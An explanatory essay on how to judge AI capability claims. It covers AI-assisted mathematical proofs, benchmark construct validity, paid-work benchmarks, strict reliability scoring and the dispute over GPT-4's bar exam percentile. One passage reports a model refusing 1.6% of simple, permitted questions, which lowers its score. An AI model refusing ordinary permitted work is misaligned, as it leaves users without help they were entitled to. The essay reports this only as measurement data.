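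Nine leading mathematicians commented on the proof's correctness and importance in a companion paper, which also gave a streamlined version. One of them, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation". OpenAI named only itself as the author, and Litt described the result as autonomous. The best-documented human contributions came in the following weeks, when mathematicians improved substantially on the result.

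The Jacobian conjecture fell in July, to a counterexample short enough to print. The conjecture is about maps that turn one list of complex numbers into another by polynomial formulas. The Jacobian determinant of such a map describes how it stretches space near each point, and if the determinant is never zero, the map can be undone in a small region around any point. The conjecture held that the map can then be undone as a whole. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 helped to find this map in three dimensions:

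$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, as the conjecture requires. But the points $(0, 0, -\tfrac14)$, $(1, -\tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ and $(-1, \tfrac32, \tfrac{13}{2})$ all go to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$, so the map has no inverse. A reader can check this by hand. For the second point, for instance, the last line gives $2 + \tfrac92 - \tfrac{13}{2} = 0$.

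In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) calls this an "extremely quick verification" but thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find the map. Each of the map's three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust, while their determinant could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant one, all of which must be zero. Tao also explains why the map sends three different points to the same point. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one, and a typical cubic can be split into such a pair in three ways. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

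Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the result in a post on X that read "hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx", which Monash Lens used as a headline. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with Isabelle, another program for verifying proofs. They report that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. Any claim about what the model can do alone depends on how much people steered it between the question and the map, though the truth of the result does not.

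The third result concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of values for $n$ true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every choice takes about $2^n$ steps. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every algorithm's worst-case running time must have an exponent that grows in proportion to $n$. In October, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly. If an algorithm took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps, the number of steps for 10,000 variables would have 31 digits, compared with 3,011 digits for trying every choice.

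Anthropic reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with "no human input", generating 14 million tokens (pieces of words). Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation. The result has a Lean version, though according to the website that hosts the paper, humans understand "some parts" of it. An OpenAI model independently found a similar result at about the same time, so the discovery was probably not a fluke of one system.

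OpenAI's algorithm doesn't make any real 3-SAT problem easier to solve. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Szeider also checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a somewhat weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. So the model settled a question about what is possible in principle.

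On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean, that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, the function is zero only at inputs whose real part is ½.

Nobody could read that much code, and a computer can also certify a proof of the wrong statement. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes four checks from the following day. The statement was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers,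 written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

Rubinstein ran separate checks at the University of Waterloo and describes them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A second, independently written checker went through the 1,484,729 declarations that the theorems depend on and found no errors. He and his colleagues also confirmed a version of about 76,000 lines that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic produced with Claude.

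This proof needed much more human guidance than the algorithm for 3-SAT. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge says he had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogue for the full problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." One of Claude's suggestions was about how long a chain of certain transformations should be, and Alpöge expected the answer to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". His timeline begins on 6 October with a result OpenAI announced and ends on 16 November.

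In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, objects to the common impression that AI solved the problem alone. He stresses that Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, shaped the work over months, and he doubts that current AI could have done it without him. Alpöge's account supports the claim that he set the direction. It doesn't settle whether an AI could have found the proof alone, and the failed attempt in August is only weak evidence that it couldn't.

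### Which successes are most informative

Bloom has criticised the use of his website as a measure of AI progress, because the problems on it vary so much in difficulty, in importance and in how hard anyone had tried to solve them. Many of those that AI solved were obscure problems that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. But Bloom makes an exception for the solutions to #90 (the unit distance conjecture), #146 and #183. All three problems were famous in their fields and had been the subject of numerous papers and partial results. He calls their solution by AI "a watershed moment". A running total of solved Erdős problems counts #90 the same as a problem that no expert had seriously tried to solve.

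Earlier human effort matters because repeated failure by capable people is the best available sign that a problem is hard. Age and fame are poorer guides. Even the Riemann hypothesis had attracted fewer direct attempts than its fame suggests, since, as Scientific American reports, most serious mathematicians thought working on it would waste their time. But effort shows only how hard a problem is for people, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a famously hard problem may be solvable with a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. A short proof doesn't show that this happened, because people find it far easier to simplify a proof once they know the result is true. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026), for example, reported a simpler refutation a month after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was first refuted.

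It also matters whether anyone named the target in advance. Bloom's website listed 652 open problems in the summer of 2026. If an AI had a 1% chance of solving each one, it would solve six or seven on average, and its makers could present the most impressive as a milestone. Its chance of solving a particular problem chosen beforehand would still be 1%. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore fixed their 68 conjectures first. Astra eventually settled five of them, including #1, which dates from 1931 and was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open.

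Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for decades, makes the same argument about the Riemann hypothesis. He says people had named it in advance, more often than any other challenge, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI, whereas after earlier successes one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. Forecasts made before the proof also make it hard to dismiss the result as expected. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem, one of a set of famous problems with million-dollar prizes, would be solved by the end of the year. Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

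Naming a target in advance prevents people from picking a convenient one afterward, but the ability used to reach it may still be narrow. Chess was also such a target. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but its skill carried over to very little else. Williams raises the same doubt about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and imagines AI models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

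A success is stronger evidence of a model's abilities the more independently the model worked. By this standard, the Riemann proof is the weakest of the four results, although it is by far the most famous. It shows what a leading mathematician and an AI can do together, which may matter most to other mathematicians, but it is poor evidence of what the AI would do for somebody without Alpöge's expertise. The 3-SAT algorithm is the strongest of the four, if Anthropic's account of it is accurate and complete.

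A success with a new method is more informative than one that repeats a standard technique, and more likely to help solve other problems. The unit distance proof was valuable in both ways. Bloom and three other mathematicians soon used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, on the sums and products of sets of numbers. Novelty is hard to judge, though, because even good solutions to open problems often combine existing ideas. After a brief look at Astra's repeated solutions, Adamczewski and Bloom thought its six disproofs of #74 contained three distinct arguments, but they expect a proper assessment to take time.

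That assessment has barely begun for the Riemann proof. Tao said in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Alpöge says his argument builds on an older one by Stepanov, with new ideas from Fourier analysis. Rubinstein has used three AI systems to help draft a 265-page guide explaining the proof in the language of classical number theory. The second version, from 22 November, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright.

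## The case that neither shows what an AI can do in real work

People who cite a score or a milestone usually go on to make a broader claim. For example, they cite a score on 66 command-line tasks as evidence that AI can do software engineering, or one proof as evidence that it can do research. Critics can accept these results and still reject the broader claims, which need a further argument that people often leave out.

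Hardly anyone notices that the argument is missing when the test-taker is a person. People expect someone who reasons well to handle both mathematics problems and legal cases, and probably to have a good memory too. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) warns that readers apply these expectations to language models as soon as a researcher calls a score "reasoning". Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to exam results on similar grounds, but the problem also affects tests written for machines.

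### How to check what a benchmark measures

Psychologists have worked since the 1950s on construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. Suppose an accounting firm wants an AI model to fill in tax forms and picks the one with the best score on a reasoning benchmark. The firm is assuming that the benchmark measures reasoning and that a model that reasons well will fill in the forms correctly.

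A benchmark has content validity if its tasks cover the important parts of the ability it is meant to measure. A reasoning benchmark made only of number sequences would lack it, because reasoning also includes drawing conclusions from premises and planning several steps ahead. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of the AIME, which bans calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A good score therefore doesn't predict how a model will handle larger numbers.

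Convergent and discriminant validity depend on how the scores relate to scores on other tests. If $R$ is a set of models' reasoning scores, $W$ their scores for working memory and $E$ their scores for emotional intelligence, psychological theory predicts roughly

$$\text{corr}(R, W) > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{corr}(R, E) \approx 0$$

A reasoning benchmark has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on working memory tests, because reasoning and working memory go together. It also has discriminant validity if its scores correlate only weakly with scores on emotional intelligence tests, because emotional intelligence is supposed to be a separate ability. A reasoning test with long, wordy questions might correlate with too many other tests, since it would partly measure reading.

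Criterion validity requires the score to predict an outcome outside the test. To test this, the accounting firm would have several models fill in real tax forms, count the mistakes, and see whether the models with higher reasoning scores made fewer. This check gives the most direct evidence about real work, but it is expensive because somebody has to observe the work.

Bean and colleagues examined how often researchers defend their benchmarks in any of these ways. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189 papers, and a small language model cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. For each paper, they answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its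 scoring and the authors' conclusions.

About 78% of the papers define the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions are open to dispute, such as that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% use complete real-world tasks. Only 16% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and about a third compare the models with people. About 53% offer evidence of construct validity, though even a suggestion that the design captures what users want could count as evidence.

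In their review, Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a generally valid test of school mathematics, although contamination has probably raised the scores over time. They find it more problematic to treat the scores as evidence of logical reasoning in general.

These figures don't show how many benchmarks mislead, because a benchmark may be good even if its authors never defended it. The figures are also approximate, since agreement between two experts reading the same paper averaged only 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that AI companies publish outside the conferences, and these now include some of the most realistic ones.

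Freiesleben thinks that researchers work in the wrong order, designing a reasoning benchmark first and asking later what it measures. He wants them to begin with a nomological network, which is a map of how an ability relates to particular tasks and to other abilities. For reasoning he borrows the map from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a well-supported account of human cognition. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build and check a separate benchmark for each task, and then combine the task scores $s_t$ into a score for the ability:

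$$R = \sum_t w_t s_t$$

The map supplies the tasks and their weights $w_t$ and also predicts how $R$ should correlate with other abilities. If models scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, as some studies suggest, either the benchmarks or the map would be wrong. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

Other theorists see validity differently. The psychologist Denny Borsboom considers a test valid only if the ability it measures exists in the test-taker and causes the scores, which nobody has yet shown for reasoning in a language model. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports the particular conclusion someone draws from a score. Freiesleben finds their approach too vague about what the ability is, but it suits the accounting firm better than his own, because his network could justify the word "reasoning" without showing that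 the model fills in tax forms correctly. The network also describes human abilities, and those of AI models may be organised differently.

### Guiding research and certifying readiness

How much of this evidence a benchmark needs depends on how its scores are used. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes two uses. Researchers use a score as a compass to choose between two designs, so only the ranking has to be right. A hospital or regulator uses it as a certificate to decide whether a system is good enough, so the score itself must also be accurate. By this standard, the old ImageNet scores were a good compass but unreliable as certificates, since the retest lowered them while barely changing the order.

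In 1967 Michael Scriven distinguished formative evaluation, which people do while still improving something, from summative evaluation, which they do at the end to judge whether it works. Koyejo thinks arguments about AI benchmarks go in circles because researchers defend the formative use while policy experts attack the summative one. Koyejo cites interviews with practitioners of all kinds, who used benchmarks to compare models. But those who worked on products or policy often found benchmarks inadequate for important decisions, even when they had been built in-house for the task.

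The consequences of misreading a benchmark also fall on different people. A researcher who misreads one wastes a training run, whereas a company that treats a benchmark meant to guide research as a certificate may harm its customers. The company can at least run a pilot before it commits, but a regulator often has to rely on pre-release evidence from companies that benefit from high scores. Aircraft and medical devices have certificates, but Koyejo says that nobody yet knows how to build a general one for open-ended AI systems.

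A milestone is usually less useful than a benchmark for either purpose, because it gives neither a ranking nor a failure rate.

### Chess and pronouns

Many people once regarded chess as a test of general intelligence because people have to plan, learn and concentrate to play it well. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov with much less, by searching enormous numbers of positions and rating them with rules written for chess. On a podcast from Epoch AI, Burnham counts this victory among the milestones that were supposed to indicate general AI but didn't.

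Winograd schemas were a more careful attempt. These are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." Readers know that "it" means the trophy, but would mean the suitcase if the last word were "small". Both versions have the same grammar, so a machine seemed to need knowledge of the world to work out what "it" means. Burnham recalls a list of about five conditions for the arrival of general AI, one of which was a nearly perfect score on this test. Models have since reached such scores.

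Burnham still counts the test as a partial success. He thinks high scores showed that computers could handle language flexibly, and that this ability would have been the technology of the decade even if progress had stopped with GPT-4. Adamczewski doubts that AI would have had much impact if progress had stopped when it could solve Winograd schemas. Burnham's example doesn't fully answer that doubt, because GPT-4 could do far more than resolve pronouns.

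### Benchmarks built from paid work

Designers can make a benchmark better evidence of what an AI can do in real work by building it from real work tasks. Two benchmarks from 2025, OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, try to do this for office jobs and freelance projects.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Range | 44 occupations | 23 freelance fields |
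| Origin | written by experts | real projects from Upwork |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Output | mostly documents | mostly images, video, audio and 3D models |
| Score | share of tasks where the AI's work beats or ties with a professional's | share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's |
| Best score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (July 2026) |

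*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes how OpenAI chose GDPval's tasks. OpenAI took the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP, picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager has to prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list and international standards. Experts then compare the AI's output with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie. GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 74% was made up of 60% wins and 14% ties.

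Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* has more recent results but uses a different scale, Elo ratings based on comparisons between AI models. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has a fixed rating of 1600. By the usual chess formula, Opus should win about 82% of its comparisons with DeepSeek. The ratings don't show how often either model would match a professional.

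The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from projects that clients had already paid for. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of work, worth more than $140,000. The median project is smaller than the mean, at around 11.5 hours and $200 according to Scale AI. One of the longest, at 60 hours, was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what the freelancer delivered and judge it as a reasonable client would.

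When the index came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240 projects, for Claude Fable 5. Developers have released stronger models since the index's release, but the testers have also improved the conditions. They raised the time limit per project from one hour to 24 and added a second AI agent that inspects the work and sends it back for revision. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times what the others had, because its output costs more. Better conditions can't explain the whole rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements to them.

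Grading such work is difficult. For one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but had made it with an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen. A judge has to open the 3D model in the right software to notice this.

The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match human verdicts on four earlier models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while they accepted 8.3%. It still ranked the models almost as people did, with a correlation of 0.90. In Koyejo's terms, the judge works as a compass, but a manager who read its scores as certificates would expect two to three times as much usable work as the models deliver.

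In February 2026 the best scores were 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index, so either score alone would have given a reader a badly wrong idea of AI's ability to do paid work. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* suggests that GDPval's detailed instructions favour AI, whereas freelance clients leave more unsaid. Brand and Burnham see no such difference, because both benchmarks supply all the information needed. They point instead to the longer projects on the Remote Labor Index and to AI's weakness with images and video. Project length is probably not the main reason, because the Center for AI Safety has since found that success rates on the index don't fall as projects take humans longer. AI agents that can write hours' worth of code in minutes still fail at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music.

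Neither benchmark covers a whole job. The AI gets one set of instructions and delivers one set of files, while an employee asks questions, gets feedback and has to know the company's policies. Brand and Burnham therefore expect that if an AI scored near-perfectly, office workers would delegate more and spend more time checking the results, as programmers already do. This would be a large change but would fall well short of automating their jobs. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task.

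### Whether the gap is a fault of benchmarks

Burnham and Adamczewski agree on what these scores literally mean, but not on how far to trust them beyond that. Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that answered half of GPQA's questions correctly to affect the economy much more than such models did. He admits he may have been naive, but he also sees a pattern in which designers try to capture some broad ability, AI does very well on their benchmark, and the AI's practical value lags behind. He suspects that long real-world tasks are too complex to fit into any benchmark. If so, more realistic benchmarks will disappoint too.

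Burnham thinks people expect too much. He says the pun in GDPval's name misled its makers, since the tasks show whether people can hand over self-contained work, not whether GDP will grow. He has seen AI improve greatly at such work over a year, for example at writing reports that would take him most of a day. He also argues that the enormous investment in AI and the growing revenue from its users show that the benchmarks reflected something big.

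If Adamczewski is right, people should discount a high score on the next realistic benchmark because of how the earlier ones turned out, whereas if Burnham is right, they only need to read its tasks carefully. A small effect on the economy can't settle which of them is right, because companies may need years to find uses for a new technology even if it works. Investment can't settle it either, because it reflects what investors expect, and their expectations may be based partly on benchmark scores.

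A better test would be to let an AI do an entire job. Burnham's favourite example is Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates, and he expects more case studies of this kind. They would avoid the gap between test and work, but results from a single café may not generalize.

### Right once and right every time

Workers also have to be dependable, and most benchmarks measure this poorly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) tests dependability with questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to look at a picture and count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam. The researchers kept a question only if at least three of four people had solved it and at least one of several AI models had got it wrong. They then added three variants of each, with different names, wording or layout but the same kind of task,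 for a total of 544 questions in 136 families of four.

The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. But when they had to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, their average fell to 86%. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times and estimated this stricter score from the results. If $c_j$ of the six answers to question $j$ are correct, a family's score is

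$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \frac{\binom{c_j}{4}}{\binom{6}{4}}$$

Each fraction is the chance that four answers drawn at random from the six are all correct. Suppose a model gets 23 of its 24 answers right. Its single-try score for the family is 96%, but the wrong answer lowers one fraction to 5/15 and the strict score to 33%.

| Model | Single try | Same question, four times | Whole family, four times each |
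|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The fall has different causes in different models. GPT-6.2 Astra's score barely falls when it has to answer each question four times. It fails about a dozen of the 544 questions nearly every time and gets almost all the others right. Claude Opus 5.5 loses more points with repetition, and it also refused to answer 1.6% of the time, which lowered its strict score by 4.4 points. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions that a model always fails, which users can learn to avoid. The other half comes from questions that it sometimes gets right, where users have no warning of a failure.

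These results don't show that people are more reliable than AI. Individual people got 90.8% of the original questions right, less than the best models, and nobody asked them to answer repeatedly or to try the variants. If a person had a 90.8% chance on each of 16 independent tries, all 16 would be right only about 21% of the time. The researchers also chose the questions because AI models had failed them, so a strict score of 92% doesn't mean that a model can be trusted with 92% of simple work. Strict scores do show that models with single-try scores close to 100% can differ greatly in reliability, which matters to anyone who wants to run one unsupervised.

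### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly, even across subjects, which is why the Epoch Capabilities Index can describe a model fairly well with one number. This gives defenders of benchmarks a good reply to the charge that scores show nothing beyond the test, because the scores would be largely unrelated if every benchmark measured only its own narrow tasks.

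In his essay for Epoch AI, Burnham considers two explanations for why scores on different benchmarks rise together. One is a general ability, like the general factor that psychologists find in human test scores. If so, good results on a range of benchmarks would be evidence about untested tasks. The other is that AI companies work on many subjects before each release, for example by buying training data for each one. Scores would then rise together without a common ability, and models might not improve at jobs the companies had neglected.

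There is some evidence for a general ability. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI keeps secret and that the companies are unlikely to have trained them on. They also rebuild software almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But both tasks have clear answers, and Burnham is less certain how far the improvement extends to work that is harder to check.

Model size may also be part of the explanation. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed scores from a public leaderboard with methods psychologists use on human tests. These methods produced one dominant factor, which seemed to stand in for the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model. Kearns then built a statistical model in which size influences several abilities, and those abilities influence the scores. The dominant factor disappeared,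 and the estimated abilities predicted scores on new benchmarks better than a rival method did. A single strong factor in the scores is therefore not enough to prove a general ability, though one may still exist, since larger models may be better at most things.

Release dates can produce a correlation too. Suppose each year's models are better than the previous year's at both chess puzzles and translation, for unrelated reasons. The two scores would correlate strongly across several years, though within any one year the best translator might be no better at chess than the other models.

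Strong correlations between benchmarks also make it harder to claim that each one measures the ability it is named for. To have discriminant validity, a reasoning benchmark must not correlate with tests of unrelated abilities. If it correlates with almost everything, it may be measuring how advanced a model is overall, and a company that needs good reasoning in particular would learn little from it. Correlation also does not determine how high the scores are. Scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index could be perfectly correlated and still be 70 points apart.

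A single score also leaves out differences that matter in practice. Humanity's First Exam provides another example of Claude and Gemini models having different strengths. Gemini 4 Hydrogen has a higher strict score than Claude Fable 5.2 on questions about mathematics and following procedures (93% to 83%), but a lower one on questions about pictures (48% to 62%). The margins of error overlap, so this pair alone is weak evidence. Kelly and colleagues found stronger evidence when they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low. Its strict score fell by 42 points on mathematics and procedures but by only 3 on pictures.

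People and AI models are even harder to place on one scale. Across 19 types of question, those easiest for people tended to be hardest for models, with a correlation of −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, while the models did poorly at counting objects. The researchers had picked questions that AI models failed, which may exaggerate the contrast.

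OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. In Humanity's First Exam, the same model's strict score on pictures was only 74%. Strict scoring explains only part of the gap between these results, because the model reached 92.5% on mathematics and procedures under the same scoring.

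## Professional exams: whether a human test means the same for a machine

People often judge AI by professional exams because a model's score can be compared with those of human candidates, such as the law graduates who must take the bar exam before they can practise. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". Newspapers and legal scholars repeated the claim. The pass has held up under scrutiny, but whether the score ranks in the top 10% depends on which test takers are included in the comparison.

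### How 297 points became the 90th percentile

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states share, is scored out of 400 points. Half come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from six essays and two practical tasks. Katz, Bommarito and Gao, whose team included two law professors and staff of the legal AI company Casetext, put GPT-4's total at about 297. According to ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile*, the model took the July 2022 exam and scored above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273.

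A score doesn't show what share of test-takers the model beat, and the organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. Katz and his colleagues therefore used a chart from "a recent exam administration" and wrote in a footnote to their first draft that GPT-4 was approaching the 90th percentile. The chart covered February 2019 in Illinois, which had a similar exam of its own. OpenAI's technical report put GPT-4 in the top 10% without giving a source, although it documented most of its other exam percentiles.

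Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re‑evaluating GPT‑4's bar exam performance*, objected to comparing GPT-4 with people who took the exam in February, because most of them have already failed it in July. In February 2021, 426 of the 710 people who took the Illinois exam were repeating it. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. A score of 270, the most common pass mark, was higher than 58% of February scores but only 37% of July scores. GPT-4 was at the 68th percentile on the July chart.

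Even in July, about 23% of candidates nationally are repeating the exam. Martínez wanted a comparison with first-time takers only, but nobody publishes the distribution of their scores, so he estimated it. He assumed a normal distribution with a mean of 287.6, which is twice the official average for the multiple-choice half, because the examiners scale the written half to match. He then worked out the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. With GPT-4's score at 298, as Martínez gives it, the share of first-time takers below it is

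$$\Phi\left(\frac{298 - 287.6}{35}\right) \approx 0.62$$

For the comparison with people who passed, he removed everyone below 270, about 31% of first-time takers. GPT-4 beat 62% of the whole group, and those 62 points include the 31 he removed, so its share among the rest is

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.31}{1 - 0.31} \approx 0.45$$

The paper's abstract gives the 48th percentile here, while its results give the 45th. The calculation supports the 45th, because the 48th is Martínez's figure for a score of 300.

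| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers and score are the same in every row, but its rank falls from the top tenth to the lower half as the comparison group changes. The last row compares it with newly qualified lawyers, and none of the rows compares it with lawyers who have years of experience. The improvement over GPT-3.5 is large whichever group is used. Among first-time takers, for example, GPT-3.5 was at the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 was at the 62nd.

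The 15th percentile for written work is the least certain figure in the table. Martínez calculated it by excluding everyone who scored below 135 on the written half, as if they had all failed the exam. Some of them must have passed because of their multiple-choice answers, so GPT-4's true position was probably somewhat higher.

The written score is also uncertain. Official graders follow a detailed rubric and practise on 30 sample essays until they mark consistently, but Katz's team had no such rubric. They compared GPT-4's essays with "good" answers published by the state of Maryland, without knowing what marks those answers had received, and they knew at first that they were marking a machine. Independent lawyers who later marked some samples blind gave scores at least as high. Martínez calculates that if the true written score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would drop from the 42nd percentile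 of first-time takers to the 24th on the written half. It would still have passed the exam comfortably.

On multiple choice, where marking isn't in dispute, GPT-4's score depended heavily on the prompt. It answered 70.9% of questions correctly when Martínez simply asked it to answer each one, and 79.5% with a carefully designed prompt that included worked examples. Among people who passed, these scores would be at the 48th and 82nd percentiles. There is no equivalent choice of prompt when a person takes the exam, and the exam has no rule for which prompt is fair.

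In Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), Katz and Bommarito stand by the 90th percentile and call it conservative, because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set law students back. Both points could justify a higher percentile within a given group of test-takers, but neither explains why that group should be February's. The July chart Martínez used was from 2018, so it also predates the pandemic. A better defence is that Katz and Bommarito originally made little of the percentile. Their draft was about the score, and it was OpenAI that put the top 10% claim on its website.

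### Two objections to exams as evidence

Martínez corrected the ranking, but even a correct ranking among people may be a poor guide to a machine's abilities. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil soon after GPT-4 came out.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspected that GPT-4 had seen some of the exam questions in training. Their best evidence comes from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. Horace He had pointed out that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones. They then tried problems from different dates in 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones from before 5 September, the month its training data ended, but none from after 12 September. OpenAI had checked its exams for contamination by searching the training data for three random 50-character passages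 from each question. This check would have missed a question that appeared there with different names and numbers.

This objection has little force against the bar exam result. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the bar exam was apparently the only test for which OpenAI's collaborators used a fresh exam, and that exam dates from July 2022, ten months after the training data ended. A weaker version of their argument still applies. Bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so practice on old exams may raise a model's score without making it much more useful.

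Narayanan and Kapoor's other objection would hold even if every question were new. Examiners can't watch a candidate work for a year, so they test a small sample of what a lawyer needs and infer the rest. This is reasonable for people, because someone who knows enough law to pass can usually also read a long file or notice that a client has left something out. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that passing need not imply these other skills in a language model, which has read so many similar questions that it can often answer with much shallower reasoning. Bar exams also reward knowledge of the subject more than practical skill, and models are best at knowledge. Martínez adds that GPT-4 in effect takes the exam with the books open, while people take it from memory. In psychologists' terms, a test may have construct validity for people but not for machines.

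Katz takes the opposite view. In Bucerius Law School's *OpenAI and Bucerius Center collaborate on GPT-4 evaluation paper*, he says the exam "demonstrates the kind of skills that lawyers need in the real world".

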